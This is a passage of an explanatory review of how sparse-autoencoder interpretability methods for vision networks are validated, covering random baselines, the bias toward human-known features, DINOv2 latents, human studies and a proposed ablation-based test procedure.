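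Disabling transistors one at a time showed that some were necessary for only one of the games. The chip has no transistors specifically for Donkey Kong. Each one contributes to some elementary operation, and one program may depend on it where another does not. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might still conclude that those parts were specialised for that behaviour. Some transistors also had clear tuning curves for the brightness of a pixel on the screen, although no transistor functions to represent brightness. Methods that reduce many signals to a few components found real regularities, such as the chip's clock, but did not reveal how the chip carries out instructions.

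These measurements were all accurate, but it would be a mistake to infer a transistor's function from its tuning curve. A researcher who names an SAE latent from its tuning curve takes a similar risk. A chip may be a poor substitute for a brain or a vision network, because it runs every program on the same general-purpose circuits, while a network may develop more specialised parts. The methods may well work better on such a network, but plausible results are not enough to show this, since the methods produced plausible results on the chip too.

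### Random dictionaries and random networks

Evaluating an SAE requires two baselines. The first is a partly random dictionary applied to a trained network, which shows how much of the score depends on what the SAE learned. The second is an SAE trained on a network with random weights, which shows how much depends on what the network learned.

Korznikov and colleagues used the first kind in their tests on language models. A frozen decoder keeps the dictionary's directions at random values, and a frozen encoder does the same for the weights that determine when each latent is active. In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. For BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

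| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well one or five latents can identify a concept such as sentiment, with guessing scoring 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact in the model's output without changing others.

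The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random baseline. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal, so its good scores do not show that random directions suffice.

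The more strictly frozen SAEs did worse, particularly at reconstruction and editing. Across three model layers, Korznikov and colleagues found that trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that SAEs do no better than random.

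Some of the tests, however, are too easy. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE failed two tests completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.50 on probing. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Without the frozen SAE for comparison, a researcher might have thought 0.527 was a good score.

The evidence from vision is more limited. Korznikov's team compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by looking at the images that activated their latents. In two of the four layers, some trained latents were clearer than the random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous. The team reports no scores for this comparison.

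Heap and colleagues used the second kind of baseline and found that interpretability scores did not distinguish the random language models from trained ones. An SAE can find interpretable latents in a random network because the input has structure of its own. Random layers tend to give similar inputs similar activations, so if photographs of grass resemble one another, the SAE may devote a latent to them. That latent correctly describes the activations, but it would be a false match to say that the network learned to detect grass.

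### A vision study without a floor

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested three types of SAE on three vision models and three image collections. In all 27 combinations, the SAEs reconstructed the activations well, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.89 and 0.99.

To measure interpretability, the researchers divided each image into 16 squares and used an AI model to caption each square. They gave a language model the captions from five images, along with a latent's activations, and had it infer what the latent responds to. The language model then used that description to predict the latent's activation in other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Average scores for the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

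TopK SAEs, which had recovered the most planted directions in Korznikov's artificial data, scored lowest here, with none above 0.17. But the SAEs tested here were not very sparse. About 20% of latents were active at a time in the TopK SAEs, and about half in the simplest type, so the low scores may not apply to SAEs with the usual settings. A low score can also come from a vague caption or a poor guess by the language model.

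Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the standard measures of SAE quality mostly did not correlate with one another as expected, or with the new score. A researcher can therefore make an SAE look good or bad by choosing the measure. The new score had a correlation of 0.62 with human judgements, but this estimate comes from only 14 images and its confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

As a control, the team shuffled the captions for one SAE, and its score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. The drop shows that the score depends on matching each caption to the right part of the image, but not that it depends on the vision model's training. In an untrained model, a latent that responds to green might score well on bird photographs whose captions mention leaves. The main experiments include neither an untrained vision model nor a random dictionary, so it is unclear how far above chance 0.35 is.

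### Matching the baseline to the error

| Possible source of a false match | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| The architecture produces the feature without training | The same search in several copies of the network with fresh random weights |
| A search through many units finds a few that fit | The same search with responses shuffled among the images, followed by new images for the units selected |
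| A design choice produces the feature | Networks retrained with other reasonable choices, with a count of how many develop it |
| The method gives plausible results for almost any system | The same method applied to a system whose workings are known |
| A large dictionary contains some latent that fits | A random dictionary of the same size, with the same number of active latents |
| The structure comes from the input | The same SAE on an untrained network, and on the raw pixels |

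These baselines detect different problems. A random dictionary on a trained network leaves the network's features in place, including any it had before training, so it cannot show whether the architecture produced them. An untrained network would not have exposed the problem with grid cells, because the target affects the network only through training.

A feature that also appears in a baseline may still be useful to the trained network. For example, training might barely change a unit that was already face-selective at random initialization, while later layers learn to rely on it. To find out, a researcher would have to disable the unit in the trained network and measure what the network can no longer do. Even that result would need cautious interpretation, because disabling a transistor in a microprocessor stopped one game from running without revealing what the transistor did.

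## The bias toward features that humans already know

Baselines can catch features that a method reports but the network never learned. They do not help with the opposite error, which is missing a feature the network uses because nobody looked for it. Tests based on perception science are prone to this error because they cover only features that somebody has already described. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence for what one already believes, makes the problem worse.

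### How the bias enters

The bias starts with the choice of findings to test against. Vision scientists know most about properties that people can see and experimenters can vary, such as the tilt of a line, and interpretability researchers test their methods against what is known about these properties.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) made sensible choices about which SAE latents to study, but these narrowed the search a good deal. They took only the last layer of each model, kept latents that mattered for classifying ImageNet photographs, and dropped any latent active on more than 10% of image patches. The 10% rule would probably have removed three latents that Fel and colleagues had found in DINOv2, which are active throughout the dataset and mark whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

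When labelling a latent from nine pictures, a person tends to settle on a familiar description that fits them all, and being confident in that description doesn't ensure it is correct. People in Colin's study were most confident when naming latents from DINOv2, the model whose latents they were worst at locating.

Publication may filter the results further. The Error Statistics blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) quotes the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who think that peer review rewards studies designed to show similarities between networks and people. Their claim concerns incentives and includes no count of unpublished results, but the same group has cited many published studies in which networks failed to behave like people.

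Finally, researchers keep the methods that did well. Rehn and Sommer, for example, chose the sparsity setting whose receptive fields came closest to the biological data. If an unfamiliar feature is half as likely as a familiar one to get through each of the first four steps, it is only a sixteenth as likely to reach the literature. Methods that find such features get no credit for doing so.

### Two methods compared

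An invented example shows how much the last step can cost. Suppose a network uses 1,000 features, of which vision science knows 200, and that two methods recover them as follows:

| | Known features (200) | Other features (800) | All features (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 180 (90%) | 100 (12.5%) | 280 (28%) |
| Method B | 140 (70%) | 600 (75%) | 740 (74%) |

A researcher who can check only the known features will choose method A, even though it recovers far fewer features overall. A recovers 40 more of the known features than method B, so B recovers more in total if its recovery rate on the other 800 is more than five percentage points higher.

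The test fails because the 200 known features are not representative of the 1,000. A random sample of 200 would have been large enough. A would then have scored about 28%, and a score more than six points away from that would have been rare.

A benchmark made of features that are very common in photographs, such as edges and curves, could give a high score to an SAE that misses nearly everything rarer. In the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues built, most types of SAE recovered few directions apart from the most common ones.

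The example leaves out false positives. If B also returned 10,000 latents that match nothing in the network, a researcher might still prefer A.

### Latents that are active everywhere except on the object

DINOv2 has some candidates for features that perception textbooks don't describe. Using the same SAE as in their depth analysis, Fel and colleagues looked for latents that matter to a linear probe trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents was active across much of the picture but not on the animal. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" latents.

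On a map of its activation, such a latent looks like a detector for grass or some other background. To find out what it depends on, Fel's team used a masking method called RISE. They hid random parts of the picture, ran what was left through DINOv2 and the SAE, and recorded the latent's activation. They did this 8,000 times for each explanation. The importance of pixel i is

Γᵢ = E[ f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1 ]

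Here x is the picture, m is a mask with 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, and f is the latent's activation. The formula averages the activation over all the masks that left pixel i visible. Suppose the activation is 4 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and that the masks hide the whole rabbit half the time. A pixel on the rabbit then scores 4, because the rabbit was visible in every mask that counts. A pixel on the grass scores 2. (Real masks often hide part of an animal, so the differences are more gradual.)

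The animal was the most important region in the examples Fel's team shows. The latent is therefore active on the grass but depends on the rabbit. A vision transformer moves information between tokens, so the token for a patch of grass can carry information about the rest of the picture.

An Elsewhere latent can be useful to a classifier that averages over all the patches. Suppose a rabbit covers 40 of DINOv2's 256 patches. A rabbit latent with an activation of 4 on those patches adds 160 to the total, while an Elsewhere latent with an activation of 1 on the other 216 patches adds 216.

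Fel and colleagues interpret these latents as a kind of logic: "not the object, but the object exists". This interpretation goes further than the masking test, which shows only that the latent depends on the animal being in the image. DINOv2 may spread information about the main object to every token, and the SAE may then use one latent for tokens that show the rabbit and another for tokens that only carry information about it. The team shows examples from a few classes but doesn't count how many classes have such a latent. Also, the added probe, not DINOv2 itself, used the latents to classify.

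Neither reading has a close match in the textbook. Psychologists study how people separate a figure from its background, but an Elsewhere latent also helps to identify the figure. A researcher working from a list of known features would probably label the latent "grass".

### Latents confined to register tokens

DINOv2 has five tokens besides its 256 patch tokens. One is the class token, which summarizes the image. The other four are registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image. The developers added them for global processing.

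Fel and colleagues measured how each latent's activation is spread over the 261 tokens, averaged across 1.4 million images. If pₜ is the share that falls on token t, the entropy of the spread is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent's entropy is about 8 bits if it is equally active on all tokens, 2 bits if it is equally active on only the four registers, and 0 bits if it is active on only one token.

Hundreds of latents were active only on registers, while just one was active only on the class token. The register latents responded to properties of the whole image, such as motion blur, lighting, artistic style, wide-angle distortion and the bright patterns that form when water focuses light.

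People can see most of these properties, so the latents are not foreign to human perception. But the latents have no receptive field in the usual sense, and a test built on receptive fields would miss them. Colin and colleagues trained their SAEs only on patch tokens, so their study could not have found latents confined to registers. The examples in Fel's paper may also be a biased sample of the hundreds of latents, because a latent that nobody can name is hard to use as an example.

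### Falling alignment with primates

If networks are moving away from human vision, the features known from human perception research will make up a shrinking share of those that networks use. Linsley and colleagues report that, on three benchmarks, networks' alignment with primates rose with accuracy at first and then flattened or fell.

The first is Brain-Score, the public leaderboard that was the source for the decline described earlier in how well networks predict responses in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. The best networks on the leaderboard explained about half of the neural variance.

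For the second, researchers recorded from the same area while monkeys looked at different places in natural images. Linsley's team tested several hundred networks from a public library. Of these, 111 (30%) matched human accuracy on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, and four exceeded it. Yet EVA-02, a 2023 network that exceeded human accuracy, was no better aligned with the neurons than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

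In an online game called ClickMe, players taught a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the parts that helped identify them. Linsley's team compared maps of these highlighted parts with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best-matching network captured about half of the variance in the human maps, and more accurate networks captured less.

Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data predicted the neurons better. But among the more accurate networks, none of the design choices the team examined, including size, architecture and training data, explained the differences in how well they predicted the neurons.

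These trends describe only the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy. Training can also reverse them. Networks trained to classify images while keeping their maps close to the human ones also predicted the neurons better. Current networks seem to differ from primates partly because they aren't trained to be similar.

### Can people locate and name the features?

A feature could be unlike anything in the brain and still be easy for people to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested understanding directly, using the task that Klindt and colleagues describe. People studied example images and then chose between two new ones. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

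Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which should have reduced people to guessing. Accuracy was still 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because people could use the images that barely activated the unit to rule out the wrong answer. In the original study, accuracy was higher for ResNet-50 (83%) than for ViT-B/32 (80%), but ViT-B/32 was further above its new baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23.

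Their own study avoids asking people to choose between two images. They trained TopK SAEs on six vision transformers, chose 559 ImageNet photographs from different classes, and took the three latents that mattered most for classifying each one. This gave 1,677 trials per model. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

For each latent, people saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps made with RISE. In one task they clicked where they expected the latent to respond in a new photograph. If the clicked pixel is at percentile p of the new photograph's heatmap, and the heatmap's mean value is at percentile q, the score is

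s = 0.5 · p/q if p < q, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − q)/(1 − q) otherwise

When q = 0.6, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.875. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.75 − q/2, which equals 0.5 only when q = 0.5.

In the other task, people described the latent in their own words. A separate model scored how well each description fitted the photographs (chance was 0.19), and another measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

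| Model | Locating (%) | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four of the newer general-purpose models, which are about the same size. The result is more robust for some models than for others. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B's lead over SigLIP grew from 14.6 to 16 points, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 to 1.4.

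Latents that respond to a small, well-defined part of the picture were easier to understand, and models whose latents were more local scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.91 for locating). *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a shorter paper on the locating task by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports that models also scored higher if they agreed with people about which of three quite different objects is the odd one out (a correlation of 0.84). With only six models, neither correlation can identify a cause. The study's finding that accuracy does not predict interpretability is also weak, because six models are too few to distinguish the correlation of −0.48 from zero or from a strong negative relationship.

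Training on labels may also have given ViT-S and ViT-B an advantage. They learned the ImageNet categories, which people had chosen and named, and the study selected latents by their importance for those same categories.

DINOv2's latents can score low without being spurious. When Colin and colleagues retrained its SAE from a different random start, 84% of the original latents had a reasonably close match in the new dictionary, the highest share of the six. A researcher who kept only the latents that people can locate and name would therefore discard many that reappear when the SAE is retrained.

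High scores can mislead as well. For an Elsewhere latent, a RISE heatmap highlights the animal. People would probably call the latent "rabbit", click on the rabbit and score well, without learning that the latent is active everywhere else.

### Good predictions from different features

Both kinds of evidence leave open what a similarity score means. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that a network can predict human or monkey data well while using features quite different from those that humans or monkeys use. For example, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work differently.

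The best example concerns representational similarity analysis. This method lists the distances between a network's activations for every pair of images, makes the same list from brain recordings, and correlates the two lists. Researchers often take a high correlation as a sign that the network and the brain represent objects alike.

Dujmović and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the critique, added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, at a position that indicated the category. They trained a network on these pictures, and it learned to classify them by the patch. They then chose the positions to match how similarly a monkey's neurons respond to different categories. If the neurons respond similarly to cars and planes but differently to faces, the patches for cars and planes go close together and the patch for faces goes far away. With suitable positions, the network matched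 the monkey data as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

The researchers had to arrange this coincidence, so the experiment shows only what is possible. Bowers and colleagues argue that shape and texture coincide naturally in most photographs, so a network's texture features could predict a brain's shape features. They also note that scores depend heavily on the data. One network scored 0.783 on one set of V1 recordings in Brain-Score and 0.245 on another. These doubts also apply to Linsley's neural results, because if a high score can come from the wrong features, a falling score does not prove that the features have become less like a primate's.

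Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely on controlled experiments, which change one property of an image at a time. They say that networks account for almost none of psychology's findings from such experiments.

The journal published their paper with many replies. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that some claims about networks were exaggerated but think the failures reflect networks at one point in time. Some newer networks, for example, have a shape bias similar to people's. They add that on many of the psychological tasks, every older model that works from images fails too. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) attributes the failures mainly to standard datasets and training routines. A reply co-written by Schrimpf objects that the critics offer no alternative models.

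In the reply most relevant to known answers, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) call the choice between benchmarks and experiments a false one because each has its own weakness. Large sets of natural images may not reveal which mechanism is at work. Researchers can test more precise questions with controlled experiments, but they use theory to decide what to vary, so they can miss whatever the theory leaves out. Most known answers from perception science come from controlled experiments and share this limitation.

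In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply that they do not want to abandon networks. They point to older models that cannot process photographs but explain findings about how people recognise objects from their parts. They still object to a trend of stressing successful predictions and playing down failures.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to conclude from them. For interpretability, the critics' main point still holds despite the replies. Even if an SAE latent predicts human responses, the network may be using a different feature that correlates with the human one in the images tested.

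### Why human-derived answers are still useful

One advantage of a finding from perception science is that it is fixed before a researcher looks at a latent, whereas a label can be made to fit what the researcher sees. Fel and colleagues could describe the Elsewhere latents only after the SAE had returned them, and no earlier finding could have proved the description wrong. By contrast, a test could disprove the prediction that a curve latent's response will weaken on either side of one orientation. This protection is only partial because a researcher can still choose among hundreds of findings and report the ones that worked.

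Known answers can also expose a method that misses even obvious features. Inferring that such a method performs poorly overall requires assuming that obvious features are the easiest to find. Without that assumption, a method in the two-method example that recovers 10% of the 200 known features could still recover anything from 2% to 82% of the whole thousand, and one that recovers 90% of them could recover anything from 18% to 98%. The assumption is plausible for SAEs, since they tend to recover common directions first. An SAE that misses edges has therefore probably missed rarer features too, but one that finds edges may still have missed them.

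The third defence is that natural images push any visual system towards some of the same solutions, as happened with frequency contrast in InceptionV1 and mouse cortex. Even Bowers and colleagues allow that networks may converge with biology in some important respects. Colin's study gives some support. Each of its six models agreed with people on 83–88% of judgements about small visual differences between similar pictures, but on only 41–51% of odd-one-out judgements about quite different objects, where guessing would give 33%.

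The shared solutions may therefore be mostly about how things look, and less about how they group into kinds. This fits the other evidence fairly well. The clearest cases of convergence, such as oriented edges and frequency contrast, come from early stages of processing, while Linsley's falling scores come from a late visual area and from object recognition. A researcher testing a method on a new network can probably expect to find features for edges and contrast. Features that match how people recognise objects are riskier to use as known answers, and may be riskier still in more accurate networks.

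## How the cases compare, and how to run a stronger test

A known answer is most useful when vision scientists agree on the finding, separate evidence shows that the network has the property, and researchers fix their prediction before they look at the features. None of the six cases meets all three conditions and includes both a baseline and a causal test.

| | Edges | Curves | Frequency contrast | Depth | Colour | Shape |
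|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of finding | Single neurons | Single neurons | Single neurons | Stimulus and behaviour | Behaviour | Behaviour |
| Species | Cats, monkeys, mice | Monkeys | Mice | Humans | Humans | Humans |
| How settled | Orientation tuning settled, filter shape disputed | Well supported in V4 | New, unclear in primates | Settled | Hue circle settled, unique hues disputed | Human bias well supported, contrast with networks disputed |
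| Network separately shown to have it | No network involved | Yes, in its neurons | Yes, from tuning curves and weights | Yes, with probes | Yes, in DeepCC | Encoding yes, reliance disputed |
| Prediction came first | Yes, loosely | Partly | No, the network finding came first | No, labels followed the clustering | Yes, from existing colour spaces | No feature predicted |
| Baseline | Other algorithms only | Untrained AlexNet, none for the SAE | Simulated cells, for the mice | For the probes, none for the SAE | Network trained under one light | Chance level only |
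| Causal test | None | None for the latents | Weights traced, nothing removed | None reported | Only in a language model | Images altered, features left in place |

The largest gap is in the last row. None of these studies removed SAE latents that matched a perceptual finding and then measured what the vision network could no longer do.

A well-established finding has not always led to a strong test of an interpretability method. The depth cues are the most secure of the six findings because they follow largely from geometry and optics, but Fel and colleagues named their clusters only after seeing them. Researchers studying colour and shape measured in some detail what the networks represent, but they did not test a feature-discovery method.

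The depth case is therefore the best candidate for a stronger test. It lacks an advance prediction, a baseline for the SAE and a causal test, and a researcher could add all three without new perception research.

### Checking the measure before using it

A study of attribution maps is a good model for the order of work. An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a network's decision. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of making these maps across 11 networks. The maps varied far more between methods than between separately trained copies of a network. The researchers wanted to know which maps also describe what people rely on, but nobody can compute an attribution map for a person.

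They instead kept only the pixels that a map ranked highest and tested which masked images a viewer could still recognise. If two viewers rely on the same parts of a picture, they should find the same masked images easy or hard.

Before applying this measure to people, the team tried it on pairs of networks, whose maps they could also compare directly. When ResNet-50 was one of the pair, attribution methods that gave the two networks more similar maps also tended to give more similar patterns of success on the masked images (a correlation of 0.70). The team then tested 56 people on 40 images it had not used in the earlier steps. People were still 84% accurate with 5% of the pixels visible. The team also tested the measure against the behaviour of two macaques, and the method that had ranked best among networks again did better than the one that had ranked worst.

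One control shows why accuracy alone is a poor score. When Muzellec and colleagues removed the background and left the whole object, people were 93% accurate, but how hard they found each image correlated at only 0.38 with how hard they had found the original.

The validation on networks has weaknesses. The figure of 0.70 is the highest across several mask sizes, so it overstates the typical result. The best and worst attribution methods also differed only slightly (0.73 and 0.66 on the team's behavioural measure). Finally, the validation shows only that behaviour can reveal how similar two maps are, not that either map is right. A method that only traced the edges in a picture would give similar maps for almost any two networks.

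SAE researchers could still follow the same order, starting with networks whose cues are known. For depth, they could train one small network on scenes where only elevation predicts distance, and another on scenes where only size does. If their scoring did not distinguish the two networks' latents, they would know not to use it on DINOv2.

### A procedure

Chiaburu and colleagues, who found that the usual quality scores for SAEs mostly disagree, support calls to evaluate explanations against a verifiable ground truth. For a finding from perception science, the test could run as follows:

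1. Choose a finding that vision scientists no longer dispute.
2. Show by the network's behaviour, without using the method under test, that the network has the property.
3. Write down which features the method should return and how to score them, before looking at any latent.
4. Render images in which one cue changes while the others stay the same.
5. Apply the same scoring to the baselines.
6. Remove the latents that pass and measure the effect.
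7. Report the strongest latents that match none of the predictions.

### Elevation and size in DINOv2

Danier and colleagues found that DINOv2 was among the best models on two depth cues, elevation and relative size, but their probes show only that its activations contain information about these cues. For a behavioural test, a researcher could train a depth estimator on DINOv2's activations and check whether its estimates shift when only one cue changes.

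Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on 11 models that answer questions about pictures. They rendered pairs of objects and asked the models which was closer. In some scenes, the farther object was lower in the picture, where nearer objects usually are. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in only 42.8% of these scenes and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B in only 7.4%, so both evidently rely on vertical position. But a linear readout of Qwen's activations recovered the correct order in 99.0% of them.

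The prediction in step 3 therefore has to specify whether a latent should represent a cue or depth itself. The two are hard to separate in ordinary photographs. Zou and Marttinen compared objects at clearly different heights in photographs with measured depth, and the lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs, so a latent for "low in the picture" would look much like a latent for "near".

Rendering can separate distance from image size and elevation. A 1-metre post at 4 metres looks as tall as a 2-metre post at 8 metres, so image size can stay the same while distance changes. Raising the camera moves an object's base further below the horizon without changing its distance. Tilting the camera moves the object and the horizon together in the frame, which matters for DINOv2 because it has a latent for the bottom of the image. That latent should depend on an object's position in the frame, whereas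 a true elevation latent should depend on how far the object is below the horizon.

The researcher would render every combination of elevation, size, texture and distance, then split the variance in each latent's activation among these four factors. If a latent's variance is 10 and elevation accounts for 7, its score for elevation is 70%. To pass the test for a cue, a latent might need a score above 50% and an effect significant at the 0.1% level.

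*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a similar split to separate the effects of a driving model's three inputs on its latents. It also compares the latents before and after an AI model edits the camera image, with the other two inputs unchanged. Edited photographs look more natural than rendered scenes, but the editor may make changes the researcher didn't ask for.

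### How many latents pass by chance

A count of matching latents can't be interpreted without knowing how many would match by chance. Fel's SAE has 32,000 latents. If each has a 0.1% chance of passing for a given cue by luck, about 32 will pass for each cue, or about 192 across six cues. If 50 passed for elevation, that would be clearly more than 32, but nearly two-thirds of them would still be chance matches, and we couldn't tell which ones from the count.

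Testing the 50 again on new scenes would remove most of the lucky ones, since only about 0.03 of the 32 should pass twice. It would not remove latents whose response is real but does not come from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this distinction. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. Correcting for this solves the easy cases. In the harder ones, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights.

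The researcher would therefore train SAEs on untrained copies of DINOv2 and count the latents that pass in each copy. If the copies produced 45 elevation latents on average, the 50 in the trained network would be unimpressive. With 20 untrained copies, the lowest p-value this comparison can give is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Training 20 extra SAEs takes a lot of compute, but with fewer copies the p-value could not fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researcher could also add a random dictionary of the same size, which would take less compute.

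### Images on which two explanations disagree

A latent that passes may still have more than one plausible explanation. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, in *Controversial stimuli* (2020), developed a way to choose between models of human vision that agree on ordinary images. They made images on which two models confidently disagree. If model A sees a 3 and model B sees a 7, people cannot agree with both, so their answers count against at least one model. The score for such an image is

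c = min{ p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

where p_A(3) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains a 3. If A gives 0.9 for a 3 and 0.05 for a 7, and B gives 0.8 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, the score is the smallest of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8. An algorithm starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score, and an image counts as controversial if it reaches 0.75.

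The team compared nine models of handwritten digits in this way. The one that best predicted people's answers had learned what images of each digit look like, while most of the others had learned only to tell digits apart. Many images that two ordinary classifiers labeled differently looked meaningless to people, which is evidence against both classifiers as models of human perception.

The same idea could test rival explanations of a latent, with the network taking the place of the human participants. Fel and colleagues have described one of their depth clusters both as texture gradients and as something like blur. A researcher could render three scenes:

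| Scene | Texture gradient predicts | Blur predicts | Any frequency change predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly textured gravel, all in focus, receding into the distance | Active | Inactive | Weakly active, since the change is gradual |
| Sharp object in front of a background out of focus | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Fur next to a smooth wall at the same distance | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

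A latent active in both the second and third scenes would be detecting frequency changes, whatever their cause. Rendered scenes are also safer than images generated from noise, because an SAE trained on photographs may reconstruct the generated images poorly.

### Removing the latents

Passing these tests doesn't show that the network uses a latent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses small artificial networks with known features to show that an SAE latent's direction can match the true feature perfectly even if the SAE fails to activate the latent when that feature is present.

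To remove latent i, a researcher subtracts fᵢ(x)dᵢ from the activations and then runs the rest of the network. Fel's SAE describes DINOv2's output, so removing latents there could affect only a probe added afterwards. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test. Removing the 50 latents with the largest weights in an action-recognition probe reduced its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random latents left it at 19.2%. This shows which latents the probe relied on, but the video model itself might not use them. For the depth test, the SAE should describe an earlier layer, so that removing latents can affect the layers after it.

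Random latents are also a weak control, because many are rarely active and removing them changes little. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, used control latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the ones being tested. On one task, removing nine selected latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched controls left it at 93.6% on average.

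The effect should also be specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in all the others. Suppose removing the elevation latents weakens elevation's influence on the depth estimate by 60% and changes the other cues' influence by an average of 10%. The ratio is then 6. A ratio near 1 would mean the removal had just damaged the network in general.

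When removing latents changes nothing, the outcome is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that networks often have several routes to the same result, so other parts can compensate. Removing latents for several cues together might then reveal an effect that removing one group does not.

### Causal tests of vision latents so far

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, followed part of this procedure for written words. CLIP may label a photograph of something else "tiger" if that word is written across it. The team added words to photographs and picked out the latents that were more active on the altered versions than on the originals. They then removed 495 of the 49,152 latents, including some added because their directions were similar. Accuracy on one set of misleading images rose from 54% to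 79%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 percentage points. On two other sets of misleading images, accuracy rose by 6 and 4 points.

The team also set each latent to a very high value across the whole image and measured how CLIP's probabilities over 5,000 words changed. A latent scores about 1 if it moves all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten words. In the deeper layers, typically 10–15% of latents scored above 0.1.

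Joseph and colleagues add that latents reached about 550 of the words and single neurons only about 50. But the SAE had 64 times as many latents as there were neurons, so the team's sample of a quarter of each contained roughly 12,000 latents and only 192 neurons. An average neuron therefore reached more words than an average latent. A low score does not show that a latent is spurious, because the extreme setting may push the network into a state that no image produces, or the vocabulary may have no word for what the latent represents.

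A latent can also be active in one part of an image because of something in another part, as Fel's "Elsewhere" latents suggested. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a latent in CLIP that they call "Despair". In one image it was most active on a patch of floor, but a heap of spilled pills elsewhere and a frowning face together activated it.

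To check such explanations, the team started with a blank image and added patches of the original in order of estimated importance. The patches their method identified as causes restored a latent's activation better than the patches where the latent was most active. In one late layer, about 14 of the first 100 latents were active mainly in places that did not match their causes. The team judged this by eye, so the figure is approximate.

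For the depth test, the prediction should therefore be which change in the scene alters a latent, not where the latent is active. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two ways of testing a latent's importance in an aircraft classifier: blurring the patch where the latent is most active, and suppressing the latent itself. For a latent like "Despair", blurring the floor would probably have little effect, even if suppressing the latent had a large one.

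### Reporting the latents that match nothing

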